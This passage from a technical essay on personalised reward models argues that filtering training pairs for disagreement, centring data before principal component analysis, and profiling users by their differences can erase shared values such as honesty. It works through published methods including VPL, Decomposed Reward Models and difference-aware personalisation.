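Apparent agreement may come from leaving out the people who disagree. PRISM's participants were English-speaking online workers, disproportionately White, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and lacking diversity in values. Even with a balanced sample, researchers can hide a minority's views by reporting only the average. A developer who then calls the result universal is wrongly presenting the majority's view as everyone's.

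Reweighting can answer part of this objection. When Schwartz and Bardi gave eight regions of the world equal weight, the order of the ten value types stayed the same for teachers and for students. Curry and colleagues drew on societies from all inhabited regions, including hunter-gatherers, rather than relying on students and internet users. But reweighting can't recover the views of people who never took part, and an account of a whole society's morals may leave out members who disagreed. The African samples show that even a broad pattern can fail to hold in a large part of the world.

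The objection is therefore convincing against claims that a value is universal, but less convincing against having a list of shared values, because leaving those values to a variance rule isn't neutral either. Developers also need only the values that their users share, which they can check with those users and check again when the system reaches a new country or age group.

### A test for a shared value

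To check whether people share a value, developers can estimate each person's weight on the corresponding feature from comparisons in which the responses differ on that feature. They can then look at the mean and spread of the weights and the share of people whose weights have the same sign, both overall and within each subgroup.

Suppose there are 1,000 users, 900 in a larger group and 100 in a smaller one, and each user places a weight on two features. The first is honesty, which half of each group weights at 2.5 and half at 1.5. The second is caution, a tendency to avoid sensitive topics. Half of the larger group weights caution at 2.9 and half at 1.9, while half of the smaller group weights it at −1.1 and half at −2.1.

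| | Honesty | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight, all users | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation, all users | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Share with a positive weight | 100% | 90% |
| Mean weight, larger group | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Mean weight, smaller group | 2.0 | −1.6 |

The two means are identical, so a developer who looked only at averages would protect both features. The 90% majority for caution could also be mistaken for consensus. The larger spread is a warning, but it could simply mean that some people like caution more than others do. The subgroup results show that caution is not a shared value, because the smaller group wants the opposite of what the larger group wants. If the developer protects caution with a weight of 2 for everyone, the model will predict that an average member of the smaller group prefers a cautious answer to an otherwise equal one 88% of the time, when the true figure is 17%.

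Honesty belongs on the list of shared values, and caution should remain a weight set for each user. The developer may still require caution on some topics, but would have to justify that rule without claiming that users share the value.

With real data, the weights are estimates. If each estimate has a standard error of 1.5, about 10% of these users will appear to dislike honesty although none of them do, and honesty will look as disputed as caution. To tell the two cases apart, the developer can ask the apparent dissenters to make more comparisons. Most of those who seemed to dislike honesty will turn out to like it, while those who dislike caution will keep choosing against it.

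Age, gender, country and language are obvious subgroups to compare, but the low agreement within groups in the study by Ali and colleagues suggests that many differences won't follow these lines. Developers should also plot each person's weight and look for a separate cluster on the other side of zero from the majority. A small sample may contain no dissenters. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a minority that makes up 5% of users, a developer needs a random sample of 59 people, and measuring that minority's average weight takes many more.

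A value that passes still needs a check on trade-offs. The developer can show people pairs of responses in which one is more honest and the other is kinder, then repeat this with other values that matter to users in place of kindness. If people who give honesty similar weight choose differently, as the two poets did, the developer should protect honesty's weight without fixing which value takes priority.

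## Choosing comparisons and questions without discarding agreement

A list of shared values helps only if the training data contain comparisons from which a model can learn those values. In the four-person example, joint fitting kept honesty because the data included choices between honest and false answers. Researchers who study personalisation often remove such comparisons before training because everyone answers them alike, so they can't show whether a model has learned an individual's taste.

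### Variational Preference Learning

The best-documented case is Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024. VPL trains an encoder and a reward model together. The encoder turns a few comparisons that one user has already made into a list of numbers, called the user variable. The reward model takes this variable as an extra input when it scores each response, so the same response can get different scores for different users.

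The encoder outputs a range of plausible values, which is wide when a user's answers reveal little. To serve a new user, developers collect some answers (two to eight in the language experiments) and run them through the encoder. This design doesn't remove shared values, because the reward model can score honest responses higher for every user as long as the training data contain choices that teach it to.

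### Honesty as one user's taste

Large datasets of real users with conflicting preferences did not exist, so Poddar and colleagues built one called UltraFeedback-P. They started from UltraFeedback, which contains 64,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user prefers whichever response scores higher on just one of these qualities. In the two-user version, one user cares only about helpfulness and the other only about honesty, which makes honesty a matter of one user's taste.

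Poddar and colleagues then removed every pair on which the two users agreed or were undecided, leaving about 4,000 pairs, roughly 6% of the original collection. They said they wanted a test that a model could pass only by learning conflicting preferences, and that comparisons on which users agree would not help the encoder tell those users apart. Both reasons make sense for a benchmark, but the filtered data are a poor source of general preferences.

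In every remaining pair, the more honest response is also the less helpful one. If one response had been both more honest and more helpful, both users would have chosen it and the filter would have removed the pair. The user who cares about helpfulness therefore always picks the less honest response. A model could predict all of this user's choices by learning that they dislike honesty, when they are indifferent to it. Poddar and colleagues did not test whether their models learned this, but the filtered data contain no pair that would correct the mistake.

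Because of this filter, the ordinary reward model scored only 49.8% on the two-user data. In a test with one simulated user who cared only about honesty, the ordinary model scored 77.0% and VPL 77.2%. An ordinary model can therefore learn honesty from responses like these when no other user's choices conflict with that preference.

A second dataset, Pets, shows how much the choice of pairs affects the results. Each response describes birds, dogs, cats or rabbits. Both groups of simulated users like birds most and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. The groups therefore disagree on only one of the six possible pairs of animals.

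| Test data | Ordinary reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four users | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The ordinary model scores above 50% on disputed pairs because one group is larger and the model predicts that group's preferences. If it predicted the other five comparisons perfectly, we would expect about 94% on all pairs, close to the actual figure. VPL's advantage shrinks from 37 points to 5 when the agreed comparisons are included again.

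The full Pets dataset is also a small example of how to keep agreement. The encoder received only comparisons of dogs with cats, which identify the user, while the reward model trained on all six kinds of comparison. VPL reached 100% accuracy, so it must have learned both the shared preferences and the disputed one. However, the task is very simple, and Poddar and colleagues do not report how a model trained only on dogs and cats would rank birds and rabbits.

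### How the filter changes people's apparent weights

Real people are less consistent than these simulated users, so some pairs that differ in a shared value pass the filter, but those pairs understate how strongly people hold the value. Suppose the four people from the earlier example, who all give honesty a weight of 3, compare answers that differ only by one unit of honesty. Each person picks the honest answer 95% of the time, and all four agree on it in 82% of pairs. A filter that drops unanimous pairs removes that 82% and keeps the pairs where at least one person chose the false answer. Only 73% of the choices in those pairs favour honesty.

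The same filter removes only 8% of pairs that differ by one unit of formality. If we now fit each person's weights jointly to the filtered data, we get the following:

| First person's weight | All pairs | Disputed pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Formality | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With these weights, the probability that the first person prefers an honest, informal answer to a false, formal one falls from 88% to 48%. Joint fitting can't undo the effect of filtering pairs by how people answered.

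### Studies that reuse the filtered data

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the two-user data from UltraFeedback-P. Without examples of the user's earlier choices, the models got 48% and 50% right even on their training data. With the examples, they got 97% and almost 100%. This gain may have little to do with learning preferences. In tests across several datasets, when Wang and colleagues reversed the examples to describe a user with the opposite taste, the models kept 86% of their correct predictions on average.

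In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026), an ordinary reward model scores 62% on the two-user data. That would be impossible if two equally common users disagreed on every pair, so this version of the data probably includes some pairs on which they agree.

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) kept some pairs on which users agreed and scored them separately. It started from the four-user data, from which Poddar and colleagues had removed only the pairs that all four users ranked alike, so pairs on which helpfulness and honesty agree remain if one of the other two attributes disagrees. The ordinary model scored 74.5% on pairs that both groups ranked alike and 49.9% on disputed ones. VPL, with only eight answers from each user, scored 72.7% and 50.3%. Neither model had learned anything useful about individuals, which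 the overall scores of 61.8% and 61.1% do not show. These data still lack the clearest cases, in which one response is better on all four attributes.

### How many pairs are disputed, and why

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement in three datasets used to compare personalisation methods. They counted a pair as disputed if at least one user differed from the rest, and as highly disputed if at least 30% of users differed from the majority.

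| Dataset | Users | Disputed | Highly disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% |
| TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 27% |

P-SOUPS uses opposite preferences for expertise, informativeness and style, with responses from a model prompted to suit them. Dong and colleagues point out that this design causes the near-universal disagreement. PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models as simulated users, and on most disputed pairs only one or two of them differ from the rest. Researchers can also increase the disagreement between simulated users. *PAFO* (2026) simulates users as mixtures of ten reward models and, to get "stronger preference bias", uses a setting that makes nearly every user follow just one of them.

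TL;DR contains human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. Its pairs were not written to divide people, but some of the disagreement may still be error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 cases. People with fixed preferences would be this consistent if they picked the wrong response 20% of the time. Five people with identical preferences and that error rate would disagree on 67% of pairs, more than the 49% in TL;DR. Summaries may be easier to judge, so the error rate in TL;DR could well be lower. But anyone who keeps only disputed pairs will keep many mistakes along with the real differences in taste.

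### Newer benchmarks

Selection for disagreement has continued in benchmarks that draw on real users. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. They filtered the data in three steps:

| Pairs remaining | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
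|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 | 68,371 |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 | 52,580 |
| Pairs suitable for personalisation | 3,927 | 26,663 |
| Pairs on which five AI judges did not all agree | 1,338 | 16,705 |

In the second step, a language model judged whether reasonable people could disagree about the responses. It was told to treat factually incorrect responses as unsuitable, along with pairs that differ only in correctness or completeness. None of PRISM's participants opposed truthfulness, yet these rules exclude many of the pairs that test it. The last step used agreement between AI models to remove obvious choices and likely mistakes by users, but agreement between models doesn't prove that people would agree.

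The similarly named *Personalized RewardBench* covers three "high-variance domains": arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. For each pair of responses, a model wrote one to satisfy a user's criteria and the other to avoid them, so that the comparison would test fit to the user rather than general quality. A high score on either benchmark is evidence that a model predicts individual tastes, but not that it has kept shared values.

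Researchers sometimes discard cases of disagreement instead. For *BenchPreS* (2026), three annotators judged whether a stored user preference applied in a given situation, such as a formal letter. They agreed on 94.3% of cases, and the researchers dropped the rest because the benchmark needed clear right answers.

Low agreement in a dataset doesn't prove that its creators selected for disagreement. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), people who compared app screen designs had an agreement score of only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this may reflect real disagreement because design is largely a matter of taste. To tell selection from real disagreement, we need to know how a dataset's creators chose its pairs and how often people agreed before any filtering. This also applies to opinion benchmarks such as OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, which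 consist of multiple-choice survey questions. If researchers keep only the questions that split respondents, they lose the opinions nearly everyone shares.

### Questions that reveal the most about a user

A system that asks new users questions can lose shared values in a similar way. Answering questions takes effort, so developers look for the few that reveal the most. Poddar and colleagues choose the set of questions with the highest mutual information between the answers and the user variable. For one question with answer y and user variable z, this is

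I(z; y) = H(y) − average of H(y | z).

H is entropy, measured here in bits. H(y) is our uncertainty about the answer before we know anything about the user, and H(y | z) is what remains once we know the user variable. The difference is how much we learn about the user from the answer.

Suppose a new user is equally likely to resemble any of the four people. They would choose a formal answer over an informal one with a probability of 50%, so their choice has one bit of uncertainty. If we knew which person they resembled, the probability would be 73% or 27%, and the uncertainty would be 0.84 bits. Asking the question therefore provides 0.16 bits of information about which person they resemble. They would choose an honest answer over a false one with a probability of 95% whichever person they resemble, so asking about honesty provides no information. Even if two of the four people had an honesty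 weight of 3.1 and the other two had 2.9, it would provide only 0.0003 bits, about 500 times less than the question about formality.

With this criterion, Poddar and colleagues needed half as many questions as with random selection to reach the same performance in simulated robot tasks. They choose the questions after training the reward model, so the criterion doesn't damage what the model has already learned. But if developers later train on the answers, that data will contain almost no choices about honesty.

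The criterion can also fail with new groups of users, because it estimates a question's value from the users in the training data. If those users all agreed about honesty, the system will not ask new users about it and won't learn if some of them disagree.

### When unanimous pairs can be left out

Dong and colleagues defend the focus on disagreement by arguing that when all users prefer A to B, developers can teach that preference through standard alignment, without personalisation. The argument is sound as far as individual differences are concerned.

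The defence holds for the whole system if an earlier stage has taught the shared value and the later stage preserves it. Suppose a developer first trains a reward model on everyone's comparisons, then freezes it and adds a separate score for each user's tastes. A formal answer may gain a point for one user, but an honest answer still gets its three points from the frozen model. The developer must also make sure the added scores don't penalise honesty, as they could if they came from data like UltraFeedback-P.

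If the developer instead keeps training the same model on disputed pairs, the model can lose what it learned earlier. Dong and colleagues found that fine-tuning for individual users could make a reward model less safe. The language experiments with VPL had no earlier reward model to preserve, because Poddar and colleagues trained general language models directly on the selected pairs.

Poddar and colleagues also ask when a model should put more universal values ahead of a user's preferences, and suggest that designers could list topics on which it should not personalise. Such a list works only if the model has learned those universal values, and disputed pairs are a poor source for learning them.

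### Keeping a set of unanimous pairs

Developers can fix this by setting aside unanimous pairs before filtering and including them when training the reward model. They should sample these pairs separately for each protected value. Suppose annotators agree on 10,000 pairs, mostly because one response is off-topic, and only 100 of those pairs differ in honesty. A random sample of 500 would contain about five honesty pairs. The developer can instead sample directly from the 100, and have annotators compare new pairs if that is too few.

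Some of the retained pairs should set the protected value against a feature users disagree about. A choice between an honest, informal answer and a false, formal one shows how much honesty counts relative to formality. In 75% of such comparisons in the four-person example, all four people choose the honest answer, so a filter for disagreement would remove most of these comparisons. The retained pairs should also cover the contexts where the value applies, such as medical advice.

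Unanimity among a few annotators is not enough reason to protect a preference. If 90% of people want a chatbot to avoid sensitive topics, three randomly chosen annotators will all prefer the cautious answer 73% of the time. Developers should therefore start from the list of values they have checked across subgroups, then look for pairs of responses that differ on those values.

They also need to correct for the sampling. If they keep every disputed pair but only one unanimous pair in ten, each retained unanimous pair should count ten times in the total penalty. In the four-person example, adding a tenth of the unanimous pairs raises the fitted weight on honesty from 1.0 to only 1.5 without this correction, but returns it to 3 with the correction. Training on unanimous pairs alone would make the weight grow without limit, because the data would contain no dissent.

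The simplest approach is to keep all newly written pairs, whatever the annotators choose. Filtering pairs by the annotators' answers distorts the estimated weight, but it's fine to choose pairs because their responses differ in honesty.

The training data still needs a substantial share of disputed comparisons. Kim and Kim found that VPL's reward model sometimes ignored the user variable and gave everyone the same scores, including in every setting they tried on the four-user data. Developers can guard against this by using disputed comparisons to identify users while training the reward model on both disputed and agreed comparisons, as in the full Pets data.

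Questionnaires for new users can follow the same plan. Most questions can be those that reveal the most about individual taste, with one place reserved for a question about a protected value. That question would vary from user to user. One answer reveals little about the user, but answers from thousands of users would show whether people still share each value and whether a new group disagrees.

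## Choosing features when the method looks for differences

A developer who keeps unanimous pairs in the training data can still lose the information in them when choosing features. Some methods choose features by applying principal component analysis to pairs of responses, and others describe each user by how they differ from other users. Both start from differences, but only the second compares people.

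### Decomposed Reward Models

Luo and colleagues call their use of principal component analysis Decomposed Reward Models. They wanted to get many reward models from ordinary comparisons, without asking annotators to rate each quality separately.

A language model or an existing reward model first turns each prompt and response into an embedding φ, a long list of numbers that represents the text. For the smallest model in the study, Gemma-2B, the list has 2,048 entries. For each comparison, Luo and colleagues subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's:

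z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected).

They did this for about 550,000 comparisons and computed the covariance matrix of the differences, which records how much they vary in every direction. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance along it. Each eigenvector serves as a reward head, a list of weights w that gives a response the score w · φ. Principal component analysis doesn't determine an eigenvector's sign, so a component related to humour could either reward jokes or penalise them. Luo and colleagues therefore kept both signs of the top 50 components, which gave them 100 heads.

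To serve a new user, they take a few of that user's comparisons and compute the average penalty L of each head on them. Head i gets the weight

k_i = e^(−L_i) / Σ_j e^(−L_j),

and the user's reward is the weighted sum of the heads. No further training is necessary.

### What centring removes

The average of all the differences, μ, points from rejected responses towards chosen ones. If people nearly always choose honest answers, μ points strongly towards honesty. Centring removes μ before the analysis ranks directions.

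Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by one unit of honesty and one unit of formality, and the two features are unrelated. People choose the more honest response 95% of the time and the more formal one half the time.

| Chosen minus rejected | Honesty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mean square | 1 | 1 |
| Variance (mean square after centring) | 0.19 | 1 |

The responses differ equally on both features, but after centring, formality has five times the variance of honesty. If people picked the honest response only half the time, honesty's variance would rise to 1, the same as formality's. In this example, a feature ranks lower the more consistently people prefer it.

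The paper's derivation depends on centring. Luo and colleagues start from the usual training objective for a reward head, with a penalty λ on large weights. When scores are small, the slope of that objective is approximately

½ μ − ¼ S w − 2λ w,

where S is the matrix of mean squared differences before centring. They assume that the differences average to zero, which removes the first term, and set the rest to zero. This leaves an equation of the form "S times w equals a constant times w", which defines an eigenvector.

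However, Luo and colleagues don't work out the constant, which is −8λ. A matrix of mean squares can't have a negative eigenvalue, so the only solution is w = 0. This makes sense, because if chosen responses are no better than rejected ones on average in any direction, there is no average difference for a linear score to fit. If the mean difference μ is kept, the solution is w = 2(S + 8λI)⁻¹ μ, where I is the identity matrix. An ordinary reward head is thus the mean difference, adjusted for how much responses vary in each direction. Luo and colleagues describe the link between preference learning and principal components as approximate, and the case for their heads depends on the experiments.

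Their implementation also centres the data. They report using the *PCA* function from scikit-learn, a Python library, with its default settings. According to the documentation, the function centres the input before the decomposition, and no setting turns this off.

The top components capture more of the mean direction in some models than in others. *HeadEdit* (2026) measured this while studying how to control when a language model calls an external tool such as a search engine. The top eight centred components captured 79.6% of the mean direction's squared length in a Gemma model, 62.1% in a Qwen model and 43.0% in a Llama model. The mean contrast in Llama was less aligned with the directions of greatest variation, but it was no weaker. This is direct evidence that centring can discard a signal common to all pairs, though the signal concerned tool use and not people's preferences.

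### How the heads did on safety

Luo and colleagues tested their heads on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models with a safety section. They compared these heads with a single head trained on the same data, using embeddings from two existing reward models.

| Accuracy on safety | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained head | 75.9% | 86.8% |
| Best of the top 100 heads | 74.5% | 88.6% |
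| *After weighting heads with 15 examples:* | | |
| Single trained head, for comparison | 75.9% | 89.1% |
| Decomposed heads | 78.3% | 88.5% |
| Random heads | 80.0% | 90.3% |

Centring does not appear to have removed safety altogether, since one of the heads beat the single trained head on safety on Llama, and the best head on Gemma fell short by only 1.4 points. The first component, the direction of greatest variance, also had the highest overall accuracy of all the heads on both models. On Gemma it scored 73.5% across RewardBench, compared with 73.3% for the single head.

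The results contain a hint of the expected pattern. Of the nine qualities Luo and colleagues tested, safety was the only one for which no decomposed head matched the single trained head on Gemma. This was true even though they picked the best of 100 decomposed heads after seeing the test results, which favours those heads. Weighting the heads raised accuracy on humour from 69.0% to 97.5% but on safety only from 75.9% to 78.3%, and heads with random weights did slightly better on safety.

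These differences are too small to be conclusive. The weighted heads' safety scores had standard deviations of 3 to 4 points across repeated samples of examples, and the single Llama head's score differs by 2.3 points between the two experiments. With embeddings from an ordinary language model, Gemma-2-9B, the weighted heads scored 78.6% on safety and the single head scored 69.9%.

The experiments also leave out the most important case for a shared value, where the user's examples are about something else. Luo and colleagues drew each set of examples from the quality they were testing, so they used safety comparisons to weight the heads for the safety test. A real user might supply five comparisons about humour and still expect safe answers. A developer could test this case by setting the weights with humour examples and then measuring safety.

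### Why the loss can be small

Luo and colleagues don't use information about who made each choice, so honesty can vary a lot from pair to pair even if everyone agrees about it. Suppose people always choose the more honest response, and it leads in honesty by one unit in half the pairs and by five units in the other half. The average lead is 3 and the variance is 4, so centring lowers the mean square from 13 to 4 but doesn't remove honesty.

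The existing reward models probably helped as well. Their developers had trained them to distinguish good responses from bad ones, so their embeddings may vary most along the direction that separates the two. This would explain why the first component predicted people's choices so well.

A full set of eigenvectors can express any direction, including μ. Centring changes their order and orientation, but a developer who keeps all 2,048 of Gemma's components can still combine them into a head for honesty. Keeping only 50 risks losing the directions needed to do this. Luo and colleagues found little benefit in using more than 100 heads, but they measured average accuracy, which can hide the loss of one value.

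The user's own examples can also restore a shared preference. The average penalties of a head and its negative differ by exactly the average amount by which the head scores the user's chosen responses above the rejected ones. If an honesty head scores the chosen responses one point higher on average, it gets 2.7 times the weight of its negative, and the user's reward favours honesty. If the responses in each example are equally honest, the head and its negative get the same weight and cancel out, so honesty has no effect on that user's reward even though the set of heads includes it.

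### Describing users by contrast with others

Difference-aware methods compare people directly. The earliest of three related ones is Difference-aware Personalization Learning (DPL), which Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed to write product reviews in a given user's style. In *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, they argue that the differences between people are what shape their preferences.

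DPL retrieves eight of the user's past reviews and compares each one with other people's reviews of the same item. To choose these people, it sorts everyone who reviewed the item into five clusters by the similarity of their texts, then takes the most central person from each of the four clusters that don't contain the user. A language model lists how the user differs from these four people in writing style, emotional tone and the way they convey meaning. DPL then summarises the differences and the user's own reviews into a profile that guides the new review.

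If all five people write honestly, honesty won't appear on the list of differences. It can enter the profile only through the user's own reviews, which Qiu and colleagues include to retain preferences that the differences can't capture.

The same research group later replaced the written comparison with arithmetic on embeddings. In Difference-aware Embedding-based Personalization (DEP), which Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, introduced, the peers are all the other people who reviewed the same item, and

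difference = user's embedding − average of the peers' embeddings.

This is the same subtraction that removed honesty in the four-person example, applied to texts instead of weights. But DEP also gives the language model the user's full embedding. The two embeddings determine the peers' average, so this step loses no shared information.

An experiment with DEP shows the effect of having only one of them. The scores below use a metric called METEOR to measure how closely the generated reviews match what users wrote (higher is better). In every case the model also had the text of the user's past reviews.

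| Embedding supplied | Books | Films and TV | CDs and vinyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own | 0.311 | 0.233 | 0.227 |
| Difference only | 0.278 | 0.213 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.236 |

The difference alone did worse than the user's own embedding in all three categories. When the model didn't have the text of past reviews, the difference alone did better on books but still worse on the other two. This supports keeping the full user description alongside the difference, although the metric doesn't show whether the missing information was related to values.

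A third method, Difference-aware Reasoning Personalization (DRP), lets a reasoning model choose what to compare. In *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) considered DPL's three fixed dimensions too narrow. Comparison users again come from clusters other than the user's own, and a further step discards unsupported differences. On book reviews, DRP scored up to 23% higher than DPL on BLEU, another measure of overlap with the real text.

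Even when the model chooses the dimensions, it still misses shared values because its task is to find differences. Chen and colleagues measured their method's coverage by counting only features that set the user apart from others, so a trait common to everyone could not add to the total. The features fell into five categories: writing, emotion, semantics, structure and pragmatics. One profile described a user as more enthusiastic than other reviewers, with plenty of exclamation marks.

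The experiments on the three methods used Amazon reviews, plus some Yelp reviews for DPL, and scored each output by how closely it resembled the user's real review. They did not test honesty or safety. A false claim about a book would lower the score only if it made the text less like the real review.

The practical risk depends on how a developer uses the profile. In these experiments, it guided a language model that already had general training in following instructions, and a profile that omits honesty doesn't erase that training. The risk is greater if the developer treats the profile as a complete account of what the user wants, for example by asking a model to judge responses on the user's behalf. If the profile lists only enthusiasm and detail, it gives the model no reason to reject an enthusiastic, detailed falsehood. Developers can avoid this by adding the protected values to every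 profile in the same words, whether or not those values distinguish the user from others.

### Finding features first and disagreement afterwards

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for differences in a safer way. For each pair of responses, they subtract one embedding from the other, ignoring which response people chose. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents each difference with about four of 32 features, and a language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Agreement between people can't hide a feature at this stage, because their choices play no part in finding it.

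Movva and colleagues only then estimate how each feature affects people's choices. For a dataset with annotator IDs, they estimate both the average weight on a feature and its standard deviation between people. Annotators disagreed most about the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, which had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most annotators disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them.

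Even this feature has a large shared part. If the weights follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, these figures imply an average weight of about −0.38, and the shared part is 46% of the mean squared weight. A system that kept only the individual parts would predict that half of the annotators prefer paragraphs.

Movva and colleagues avoid this error by using disagreement only to decide which features to personalise. In their test, they fitted an individual weight for paragraphs and left every other feature at its average weight. With 16 conversations from each annotator, this improved a standard measure of prediction accuracy by up to 1.1%. The method can't remove a shared preference that the average model has learned. They also advise against personalising political or value-laden features, however much people differ on them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather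 Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends comparing demographic groups to find where a pooled model does the most harm, which is another way to decide what to personalise.

Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. A developer who relies on their method could have no feature for factual accuracy, even without filtering out agreement. The developer would need to measure accuracy separately, for example by using fact-checkers.

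Not every shared preference is worth protecting. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, though many of those refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 such comparisons, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Annotators for another dataset, HH-RLHF, preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. If a developer mixes such datasets, the opposing preferences can cancel out in the average.

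### Keeping the shared direction

The most direct correction for Decomposed Reward Models is to keep the mean direction as its own head. *HeadEdit* does the equivalent for tool use by adding the mean direction to the components, which guarantees that all of it is preserved. The correction takes little extra work because scikit-learn stores the average it subtracts. A developer can scale that average to length one, remove its direction from the differences, and then look for components in what remains.

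An even simpler option is to add the single trained head to the set. In the Gemma experiment, this would have raised the best safety score from 74.5% to 75.9%. The head also needs a guaranteed weight for every user, because otherwise a few comparisons about humour could lead the weighting formula to give it very little weight.

A single mean direction combines everything people prefer on average. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of winning by 19 points, so a mean head from those data would reward formatting as well as honesty, if people preferred honesty. To protect honesty in particular, the developer can average the differences over retained pairs whose responses are as similar as possible except that one is honest and the other is not.

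Leaving the data uncentred, as the library's TruncatedSVD function does, is a weaker correction. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, includes another method that centres each pair of examples on its own midpoint. This turns every difference into two opposite halves, so the data average to zero and the mean difference still counts towards the variance.

In the example with honesty and formality, leaving the data uncentred raises honesty's variance from 0.19 to 1, the same as formality's. It can't raise it further, because reversing someone's choice turns z into −z, which has the same square. Uncentred components therefore depend on how much the responses differ, regardless of which ones people chose. Agreement no longer lowers a feature's variance, but a feature on which responses seldom differ can still fall outside the top 50.

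When a developer has estimates of each person's weights on named features, the better rule is to rank the features by mean squared weight. The variance then determines which of them need individual weights. The figures for honesty and emojis here are hypothetical, and those for paragraphs come from the study by Movva and colleagues:

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation between people | Mean squared weight | Treatment |
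|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.36 | Keep, same weight for everyone |
| Paragraphs | −0.38 | 0.42 | 0.32 | Keep, fit a weight for each user |
| Emojis | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.003 | Drop |

A ranking by variance would put paragraphs far ahead, with honesty tied with emojis for last place.

Mean squared weight can also understate a value that people share, because it depends on how often responses differ. Movva and colleagues express each weight per standard deviation of the feature, so that features measured in different units can be compared. Suppose people give honesty a weight of 3 per unit, and responses differ by one unit of honesty in 4% of pairs. The standard deviation is 0.2, which gives the weight of 0.60 in the table. If responses differed in only 1% of pairs, the weight would be 0.30 and its square 0.09, well below the figure for paragraphs, although people would care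 about honesty just as much. Developers should therefore keep every feature that is on their list of protected values, regardless of its rank, and use the ranking to choose among the rest.

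## Fitting one person's weights from a few answers

A model can have a feature for honesty but no evidence of how much a particular user cares about it. A new user may give only five or ten answers, and perhaps none of them involve a choice between an honest response and a false one. The user's weight on honesty then has to come from other people's answers or a preset value.

### Separate models, separate heads and shared features

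The simplest design trains a separate model for each person. It never compares people, so it can't discard what they have in common, but it has to relearn every shared value from each person's answers. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that such a model needed more than 500 comparisons from one user to reach full performance.

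*Dealing with Disagreements* gives each annotator a separate head on a shared network. The network turns a text into 768 numbers, and each head turns those numbers into one annotator's label. The network is trained on everyone's labels, so it can learn to recognise properties that all annotators respond to, but each head learns how much those properties matter from one annotator's labels alone. One annotator's labels were enough in the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of social media posts in which 18 annotators averaged about 4,800 labels each. Across seven tasks, such as detecting hate speech and anger, the heads matched or outperformed a model trained on majority labels.

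Chatbot users won't give thousands of labels, and ten answers can't determine 768 weights. One remedy is to pool answers from similar people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group instead of each annotator. This gave better predictions than majority labels or individual models.

Another approach is to reduce the number of personal weights, as Barreto and colleagues do with reward features. They learn the features from everyone's comparisons and then freeze them, so a new user's answers determine only that user's weights. In most of their tests against other methods, each user has 32 weights. Fitting them is a logistic regression, which computers solve reliably. The researchers also suggest adding hand-made features for agreed measures such as safety and factuality. These would let the model detect an unsafe response, but it would still need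 a way to set each user's weight on safety.

### What personal weights cost

Barreto and colleagues measured how well their model predicted the choices of 500 new simulated users after different numbers of answers:

| Answers from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |
| Ordinary model, same for everyone | 62.6% |

With five answers, the personal model did worse than the ordinary one. The simulated users cared about 13 features, and many combinations of weights can explain five choices. The average user's weights would have been a reasonable guess until more answers came in, since 70% of users liked each feature, but the fitting method doesn't pull a new user's weights towards them.

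Even 50 answers can be too few for some designs. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) tested reward models that combine several specialised scorers. After adapting to 50 examples, two of these models predicted simulated users' choices worse than before.

Barreto and colleagues point out that when people agree, personal weights have no benefit and may require more data. This is because their bound on a model's error grows with the variety of predictions the model can represent, and personal weights increase that variety. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual error could be lower.

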